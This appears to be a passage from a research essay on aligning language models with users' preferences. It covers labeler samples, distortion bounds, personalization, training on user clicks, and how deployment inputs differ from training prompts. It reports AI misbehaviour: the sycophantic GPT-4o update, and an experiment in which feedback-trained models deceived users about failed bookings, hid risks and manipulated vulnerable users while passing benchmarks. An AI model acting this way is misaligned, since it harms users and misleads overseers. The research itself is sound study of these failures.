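OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT merely reflected the tastes of the labelers who trained it. It hired a separate, unscreened group of labelers who contributed no training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. OpenAI also divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had been trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out.

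This is good evidence against the worry that the model had learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but it's much weaker evidence about users. The held-out labelers came from the same two suppliers, so they probably resembled the training labelers in most of the ways that users differ from them. OpenAI called for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

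The comparison with GPT-3 also makes the test insensitive to disagreements between labelers and users. Training labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points, because it was so much better at doing what people asked. Suppose that labelers and users both prefer it 85% of the time on nine tenths of requests, but that on the remaining tenth, labelers prefer it 70% of the time and users only 30%. The overall rates would be 83.5% for labelers and 79.5% for users. Reversing the preference on a tenth of requests would change the result by only 4 points, barely more than the margin of error. To detect the reversal, OpenAI would have had to train a second model on the other group's judgments and compare the two models, or report results separately for the requests on which the groups disagreed.

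#### Preferences that no comparison reveals

Labelers can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the preference data won't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

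To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, each with one balanced response and two that expressed opposite values. Most prompts covered two contrasts from the long-running international World Values Survey: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in the models' responses covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

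That figure needs care because each person's score is based on about seven choices per contrast, which makes people look more varied than they are, while each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts. The prepared responses also expressed values more openly than an answer to a request for travel tips usually needs to. The result shows that people want different things when offered a choice, but it is weaker evidence of how often they miss the alternative in daily use.

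Developers usually generate candidate responses by sampling from one or more models with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time, and one that stressed security 30% of the time. When they instead asked a model to write all four responses at once and make them represent diverse values, these shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call the technique *negatively correlated sampling*, because one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set.

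Their next experiment separates the effect of the judge from the effect of the candidate responses. An AI grader picked whichever response to a PRISM prompt best matched one chosen value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The models hardly changed when the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. When the candidates were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The ordinary samples were too alike for even a judge with a fixed, one-sided preference to teach that preference, so hiring a different group of labelers would have failed too.

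Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly measure disagreement about a single request. The judges were still paid labelers from a data-labeling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour, so the dataset widens the range of countries and responses more than it narrows the gap between labelers and users.

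### How much users lose when one model serves everyone

Even if developers drew their labelers at random from the users, comparisons would leave out how much each person cares, as in the loan example. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much worse off this can leave users. In their model, each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and each user chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model, with β times the value in place of the score. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them.

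The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

An invented case shows where the loss comes from. Let β be 5. For a fifth of users, response A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For everyone else, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1. The first group chooses A 99% of the time. The others prefer B only weakly, so they still choose A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins 50% of comparisons, an apparent tie, although its average value is 0.2 and B's is only 0.08. No method can recover this difference from one comparison per user, no matter how many users take part.

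Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss sets a limit for every method, at a distortion of

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit. It replaces the single score with a search for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF does worse, and with a KL penalty its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

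The exponential result depends on a third response, C, which most people like best but which the starting model almost never writes. Again let β be 5. For 97% of users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth nothing. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and the others nothing. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B, and C usually wins. But B wins 3.6% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer it, and A wins only 3.2%, so the reward model scores B above A. The KL penalty keeps the model from writing C, so training leads it to write B. B's average value is 0.03, while A's is 0.19. A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any.

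Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the starting model tends to write. They conclude that diverse preferences among users do not usually make RLHF break down on their own. For a version of RLHF that caps the scores, distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to β times the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without a mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

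The two papers are compatible, and Nika Haghtalab is an author of both. Gölz and colleagues had noted that their construction relies on the mismatch and left open the case without one. The reply is convincing for a model like InstructGPT, whose comparisons mostly involved responses from the supervised models that reinforcement learning started from. It may be less reassuring for a developer who follows Zhang and colleagues and collects comparisons of deliberately varied responses, because the starting model would rarely write many of them. Varied responses reveal more preferences, but they also increase the mismatch that Oko and colleagues identify as the cause of the loss.

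The loss can be substantial even within a constant factor of the limit, because the limit grows with β. These are worst cases, though, and typical losses could be much smaller. All of these results also assume that the people who make the comparisons are a random sample of the users. If they aren't, having the wrong judges adds further loss.

### What sampling, reweighting and personalization can fix

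#### Representative sampling

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of judges matters by having panels drawn from PRISM pick a model for everyone. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 representative Americans tended to make better choices for the population than panels of 10 or panels of 100 men. Panels of 100 White Americans did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not White.

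Representative sampling therefore protects against the error in the 70–30 example, where most labelers held a view that only a minority of users shared. It requires deciding what the sample should represent. A census sample counts every adult equally, whereas a sample of messages gives more weight to heavy users and none to people who have not yet tried a chatbot.

Better sampling of judges can't make one model suit everyone. The model that Americans in PRISM chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, where chance would give 25%. Some of the remaining 55% is presumably due to individuals preferring different models for different questions, so the figure doesn't measure only disagreement between people. Better sampling also doesn't show how strongly people feel, or add responses that no candidate set contained.

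#### Reweighting the data

A developer who already has a large set of unrepresentative judgments can try to correct it with importance weights. In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) apply these weights to DPO in a method called IW-DPO. Each weight applies to a whole combination of prompt, responses and preference, so the method can handle simultaneous changes in what people ask and what they prefer, and the developer doesn't have to specify which has changed. They found the method useful in experiments on several kinds of shift.

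In the 70–30 example, each vote for A would get a weight of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and each vote for B a weight of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. A hundred labelers' votes would then count as 30 for A and 70 for B, which matches the users. But calculating those weights requires knowing what users prefer, which was the missing information. The method is useful when a small sample from deployment can correct a large dataset from labelers. The weights are then estimates, and *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) notes that there is no known unbiased way to estimate them.

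Weighting votes by group membership doesn't require knowing users' preferences, but it relies heavily on a few people. Suppose two of 40 labelers belong to a group that makes up half the users. Each of their votes would count as ten votes and everyone else's as about half a vote, so the habits of two people would decide half the outcome. If no labeler belongs to the group, there are no votes to weight. Small groups are a problem in large datasets too. In the part of Petrova and colleagues' data that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzes, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392.

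#### Personalization

Sampling and reweighting both aim at a better average. Personalization gives different users different responses, and it is the only one of these remedies that can satisfy both sides of a real disagreement. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. A model that gives every user the same mix of the two responses averages 0.5, whatever the mix. A model that is given each user's type can provide the response that user prefers and average 1.

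Their method learns a model that takes the user's groups into account, and it matches the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning for the whole population, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that it got 78% of the value of the best single mix of coffees for that group. With the new method, distortion fell to 1.08, or 93% of the best mix's value. Coffee ratings are convenient for this test because they show directly how much each person likes each option, but rating coffee is very different from judging a conversation about a divorce.

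The method needs to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. It works best when group members want the same thing, but Ali and colleagues found disagreement within groups, which suggests that members of a demographic group often want different things. Settings, memory of earlier conversations and standing requests such as "keep it short" are better guides to what an individual wants. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) cites gains of 15 to 30% over unpersonalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalization, and argues that models can serve people with minority preferences better without serving the majority worse.

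That is plausible for length or formality, where one user's choice hardly affects anyone else. But a new user has no history, and a user who doesn't know she can ask for a shorter answer won't leave a record of wanting one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* compares building one standard into the model with choosing among its outputs afterwards by each user's own standard, and finds that choosing afterwards does better for people whose standard differs from the built-in one. Choosing afterwards also requires a model that can still write what the user wants, and one that has learned to write A 99.98% of the time will rarely produce anything else.

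Some preferences are also poor guides to what a model should do. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want a human-like companion despite evidence of harm, and others who want a model that takes their side in political arguments. Gârbacea accepts that personalization can trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values and make manipulation easier. She proposes limiting personalization with safety rules that apply to every user. Those rules would again be a single standard, and somebody would have to choose who judges what belongs in it.

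## Using users' own reactions as training data

If labelers are poor stand-ins for users, developers can let users judge the answers themselves. Most chatbots already have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or emoji reactions, and a developer can also look for approval or annoyance in the user's next message. Users' reactions are the only judgments that come from the deployment distribution. The user wrote the request, so she doesn't have to guess what somebody else wanted, as a labeler does. Her judgment is also free, and it covers requests that nobody would have thought to write for a training set.

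Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this with Meta's AI chatbot by training a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a heart reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version brought in live use. Developers can therefore predict users' reactions quite well, though it is less clear that they should train a model to elicit them.

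### What a click measures

Suppose a user asks a model whether her angry email to her boss is any good. The model praises it, and she clicks thumbs-up. The next morning, she might no longer agree with the praise. She may also never find out whether sending the email left her better off. A colleague who gets similar praise for his own email finds it hollow and closes the app without clicking anything. A developer who trains on clicks sees her thumbs-up, but not her second thoughts, the email's effect on her career or the colleague's opinion.

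Clicks are not a fair sample of users' opinions in the moment either. The chance that a reaction ends up in the data is

P(request and response occur in use) × P(user reacts | request, response, user)

and the second factor varies a great deal. At Meta, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them at the end of a conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes the same problem for another reaction, copying the answer: *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that satisfied users often copy answers to knowledge questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat. A missing reaction is therefore not a complaint.

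In principle, a developer could use importance weights to correct for differences in how often people react, but not for people who never react, because the data contains none of their judgments.

Users' satisfaction also affects whether they click. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system for which 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of responses were satisfactory. A difference in click rates could produce such a gap. Suppose 830 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users click, the developer receives about 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, so about 34% of the ratings are positive.

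The developer would get the same 24 clicks if only 34% of users were satisfied and everyone clicked 2.4% of the time. The counts fit both explanations, so the developer has to know something about who clicks. In tests with simulated ratings, Morandi and Viswanathan's statistical model estimated the true quality with an error of 4 to 13 percentage points when they gave it rough prior figures for response rates, and 22 to 33 points when they didn't.

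A general excess of complaints does little harm to training. If dissatisfied users click more often regardless of the topic or the response, a reward model that predicts thumbs-up will lower every response's score by about the same amount, so their ranking won't change. Clicks harm training when some features of a response attract them for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Han and colleagues showed this in Meta's experiment. They trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts, then tested each version on live users with at least a million prompts.

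| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts as they end a conversation. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% increase was from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Everyone in that arm of the test got the more effusive chatbot, but the hearts are almost no evidence of what users who didn't leave one thought of it.

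The best evidence that users' ratings can differ from their views on reflection comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was far below average when the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't her own. Many of these transcripts contained regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. When the transcript suggested that the user had come to believe something false, approval was again above average, presumably because these users never noticed the error.

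Users' regret can thus correct some ratings, but only if they discover the problem while they are still in the conversation. The study is also limited because its ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Conversations with the potential for such harm made up less than 10% of the rated interactions, and severe cases were much rarer in ordinary use.

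### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses pleased users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

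OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

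An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favor of the flattering answer. The starting model writes both answers equally often, and the penalty coefficient λ is 0.1, as in the earlier calculation of how a majority becomes near certainty.

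| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer | How often the model flatters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | Less than 0.01% |
| One | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| Three | −0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find flattery in about one answer in 400 and reasonably approve all three.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new model while the others keep the old one. However, none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' favorable reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

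It's unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no comparison with a model trained without that signal. The episode is stronger evidence about testing. The A/B tests measured approval through thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could miss the same problems as the new training signal. A model that has become better at winning approval will tend to pass such tests, however it wins that approval. The people who noticed something wrong were paid testers, whose judgments user feedback was supposed to improve on.

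The uses of ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI admitted that people had started using it for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago", and that this use had not been a primary focus. This input shift matters because users' approval is an especially poor guide to the quality of personal advice. A user whose code doesn't run finds out within minutes and clicks thumbs-down, but a user who got too much encouragement for her plan to leave her husband may be grateful for months.

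In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also pointed out that a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

### When only a few users reward bad behavior

The GPT-4o update was easy to notice because it changed the model's behavior towards so many people. An experiment from the previous year suggests that training on user feedback could also cause harm that is much harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the reactions of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the responses.

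The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs to compare. The model talked to simulated users, trained on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then talked to more users, and so on. There were four settings:

- *Therapy:* Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
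- *Booking:* Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- *Advice:* Users were unsure about trying something harmful, and those who did try it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- *Politics:* Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

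These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers then made only some users in the therapy setting vulnerable. Vulnerable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

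A model can learn to treat vulnerable users differently because its input includes information about the user. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement gains one point from each of them but loses one point from anyone else. A model that couldn't tell users apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging everybody, so it would learn not to. If it can tell them apart, it scores highest by encouraging only the vulnerable users. In a real product, hints could come from the current conversation or a memory of earlier ones. Training on users' reactions removes a protection that paid labelers provide. Williams and colleagues note that labelers are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the particular labeler who will judge its answer.

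Harm to a small group of users is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model harmed nine in ten of them and nobody else, only 1.8% of all conversations would be harmful. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and average approval would go up. Standard benchmarks also tend to miss the behavior because their prompts rarely contain the hints that trigger it. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

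The researchers tried two kinds of remedy, and neither was reliable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could falsely reassure developers.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned instead to make users doubt that they wanted to go.

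The experiment used simulated users who rewarded bad behavior much more consistently than real people would. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiment therefore can't show how often commercial training produces targeted manipulation. It does show that such manipulation can arise without anyone intending it, and that a developer can't rule it out just because the other 98% of users have good sense.

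### What developers can learn from users' words

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user turn in 109 conversations from two public collections. Most of the later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare, and some of it was for complying with improper requests. The researchers also trained models on answers that a stronger model had rewritten in response to the complaints. Compared with training on answers that the stronger model wrote from scratch, this generally improved results on a benchmark of short questions and worsened them on a benchmark of long, detailed ones.

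More recently, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) defended this kind of feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise faulty answers with or without the user's complaint. On 1,000 real examples, a larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of feedback, because an AI judge decided whether each revision addressed the user's complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had seen the complaint. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the judge on these real examples. A second test is more convincing because the researchers inserted errors into good answers, so they knew what needed fixing, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge. In that test, feedback raised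 the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

The same study suggests why others had found little benefit. The researchers took real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, then asked an AI judge that hadn't seen the complaint which revision was better. The judge chose the successful revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If AI graders miss what bothered the user, they can't fully replace her, though they can filter some of the noise in her feedback. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a related mismatch on question-and-answer sites, where models trying to write popular answers add more explicit reasoning than upvotes seem to reward.

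A complaint may also apply only to the person who made it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a model shouldn't learn from it that everyone wants vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI filter that classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to all future users who ask the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) focuses on this problem and aims to limit each learned change to the conditions in which the feedback supports it.

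Other researchers filter the conversations less. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's next message first. Training on raw conversations this way improved instruction-following, and irrelevant messages had little effect. But the method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to mislead the model, so developers still need another way to protect against such attempts.

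Meta's more recent work relies on users' reactions less than the heart experiment did. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several kinds of user reaction but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. They ended up using only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and only to select example responses for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared responses to requests drawn partly from real traffic.

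This division of labor makes sense because taking requests from users reduces input shift, while relying on annotators' judgments makes the model harder to corrupt with easily won approval. But the preference shift between annotators and users remains. Meta checks for it only indirectly, by testing whether a new version increases engagement, as seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did. Engagement is also a measure of what users do, and a person can spend more time with a chatbot without benefiting.

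### How a model changes its own users

A new model trained on users' reactions can change who comes back, what they ask and how much they tell it, although the training assumes that users stay the same while the model learns from them. Their reactions to the new model then shape the next one.

Suppose half of an effusive chatbot's users like effusive answers and half dislike them. Each month, 95% of the first group and 80% of the second stay, and nobody new joins. After six months, people who like effusive answers make up 74% of the remaining users. If 90% of them and 50% of the others approve of a typical answer, average approval has risen from 70% to about 80%, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed. A developer who trained the next version on these ratings would make it even more effusive, and most of the users who dislike effusive answers would already have left.

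The character models give some evidence of how quickly conditions change. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 56 to 58% in the three later batches, which ran to the end of December. In batches where the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, its accuracy on later data was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues also trained the same model on requests from users of either the latest version or earlier ones. In a live test, training on the latest requests led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. These results show that data from older models becomes less useful, but not how much of the change came from users and how much from the models' own responses, which are also part of later conversations.

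The loop is hard to observe directly. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but a release alone wouldn't explain a rise that took several months. Users may have come to trust Claude more and confided in it more. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Or the models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people clicked thumbs-down over broken code and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated. A developer who saw only the ratings could mistake any of these changes for a change in what users want.

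The loop can also help users. When a model becomes good at something new, people ask for it more often, and the developer can see from their requests where the model still falls short. Developers can learn about such uses only from fresh deployment data, including the growth in requests for personal advice, which OpenAI had underestimated.

Longer-term measures can make up for some of what immediate clicks miss. In Meta's data, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages that new users hearted on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds that they remained active in their second week. But this is a correlation, and Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual responses than hearts are. Retention figures also don't distinguish users who return because the advice worked from those who return because they no longer feel able to decide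 without it. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study had come to ask whether to shower or eat first.

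## How inputs in use differ from training prompts

Better judges can improve a model's answers only to the prompts it trains on. The inputs it receives after release differ from those prompts in number, in how much the developer controls them, and in how they change over time. Each difference causes its own problems, some much easier to correct than others.

### Number

OpenAI ran InstructGPT's reinforcement learning on 31,144 prompts from about 5,200 users. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week, according to Chatterji and colleagues. That is nearly 30,000 messages a second, about the number of prompts used in that whole stage of InstructGPT's training.

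Training sets have grown since InstructGPT, but so has traffic. The roughly one million fine-tuning examples of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, equal 34 seconds of ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry saying ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion in two months. Developers' use has grown even faster. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to models from many companies, handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

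These ratios overstate the problem. Many messages aren't separate requests. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "10 more", which means nothing without the message before it. Also, the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If a kind of request makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 31,144 prompts would estimate its share with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, whether users sent a million messages or 18 billion.

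The number of messages matters mainly for rare requests. A request made in one message in a million would reach ChatGPT 18,000 times a week. A random sample of 31,144 prompts would have a 97% chance of containing no example of it, though InstructGPT's prompts were not a random sample.

### What curation takes out

Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. They made some of them arbitrary tasks, for variety, and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. The prompts for reinforcement learning all came from customers, but OpenAI selected and filtered them.

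| Step | What it removes | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping any prompt contained in another | Repeats of popular requests | Input shift |
| Keeping about 200 prompts per organization | Most requests from the heaviest customers | Input shift |
| Dropping prompts with personal information | Requests such as "reply to this letter", with names and addresses in the letter | Coverage gap |
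| Dropping prompts over about 1,000 tokens | Long documents, transcripts and programs | Coverage gap |

The cap on prompts per organization can greatly change the mix of requests. Suppose one company sends 90,000 requests to sort customer complaints, while 100 small customers send 100 varied requests each. The company accounts for 90% of use but only 200 of the 10,200 prompts that remain after the cap, or 2%. A developer could still correct an estimate of the failure rate in use by giving each of the company's prompts a weight of about 46, because examples of its requests remain in the data, but weighting can't correct for the letters and long documents that were removed.

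OpenAI had good reason to make its training prompts less like its traffic, because a developer who wants a model to handle many kinds of request needs examples of each kind more than it needs them in the right proportions. Without the cap, nine tenths of the training prompts in this example would have involved one company's complaints. The filters for length and personal information don't improve coverage in this way, though the personal information filter protects customers.

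The resulting prompts were short and nearly all in English. Half had 62 tokens or fewer (around 45 English words), and the average was 166 tokens.

### What reaches a deployed model

After release, many people and programs supply the model's input. An operator, a business or developer that builds a product on the model, writes the system prompt. The user types a request and may paste in a document such as a contract. The product may add notes from earlier conversations, web pages from a search and the output of other software. In agentic use, where the model carries out a task by calling tools over many steps, the user's words can be a tiny part of what the model reads.

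These additions make inputs much longer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of OpenRouter's traffic, but not the text itself. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. The late 2025 average was about 36 times the length of InstructGPT's average training prompt, and OpenAI's length filter would have rejected a prompt that long. OpenRouter mostly serves developers, so a typical question to a consumer chatbot is probably much shorter.

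Synthetic prompts can be unrealistically short or long. In Alpaca, an early public training set, a language model wrote the prompts. They average 18 tokens, and only one in a hundred exceeds 75, according to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026). In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, the opening prompts average 267 tokens, and one in a hundred exceeds 3,264.

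At the Brazilian bank Nubank, by contrast, the synthetic text was too long. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested the bank's customer support agent on customers played by a language model. The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers. Even so, across four versions of the agent, failure scores in simulation correlated highly with those in real use. Four versions is a small sample, but the result suggests that unrealistic inputs can still show which version is better. They are less suited to teaching a model how to respond to customers who type only a few words and leave it to infer the rest.

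Inputs also vary in language. According to OpenAI, among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in share since July 2023. Some users mix languages within a message. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question in Chinese about how to write a paper's "introduction", with that one word in English. Labelers who invent prompts usually know what they want to ask and spell it correctly, but users' messages can be unclear or misspelled. The paper's other examples include a user who wanted a "ceer model paragraph" and one who wrote only that they were buying a junkyard car that "hasnt ran since 1975".

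### Long conversations

Most conversations are short, but a few are long. In WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations built by Zhao and colleagues, 59% consist of a single request and reply, and 3.7% have more than ten such exchanges. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that 81% of programming conversations have a single exchange and 3% have ten or more.

Counting conversations understates how many of a model's replies come late in long ones. WildChat conversations average 2.52 exchanges, but the longest 3.7% have at least 11 each, so they contain at least 16% of all exchanges.

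Newer collections have longer conversations. *ShareChat* (2025), which gathers 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, reports an average of 4.62 exchanges per conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzed the same collection and found a median of three exchanges for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A few very long conversations raised the means to 7.5 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini. For Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, the median was one and the mean was 1.6.

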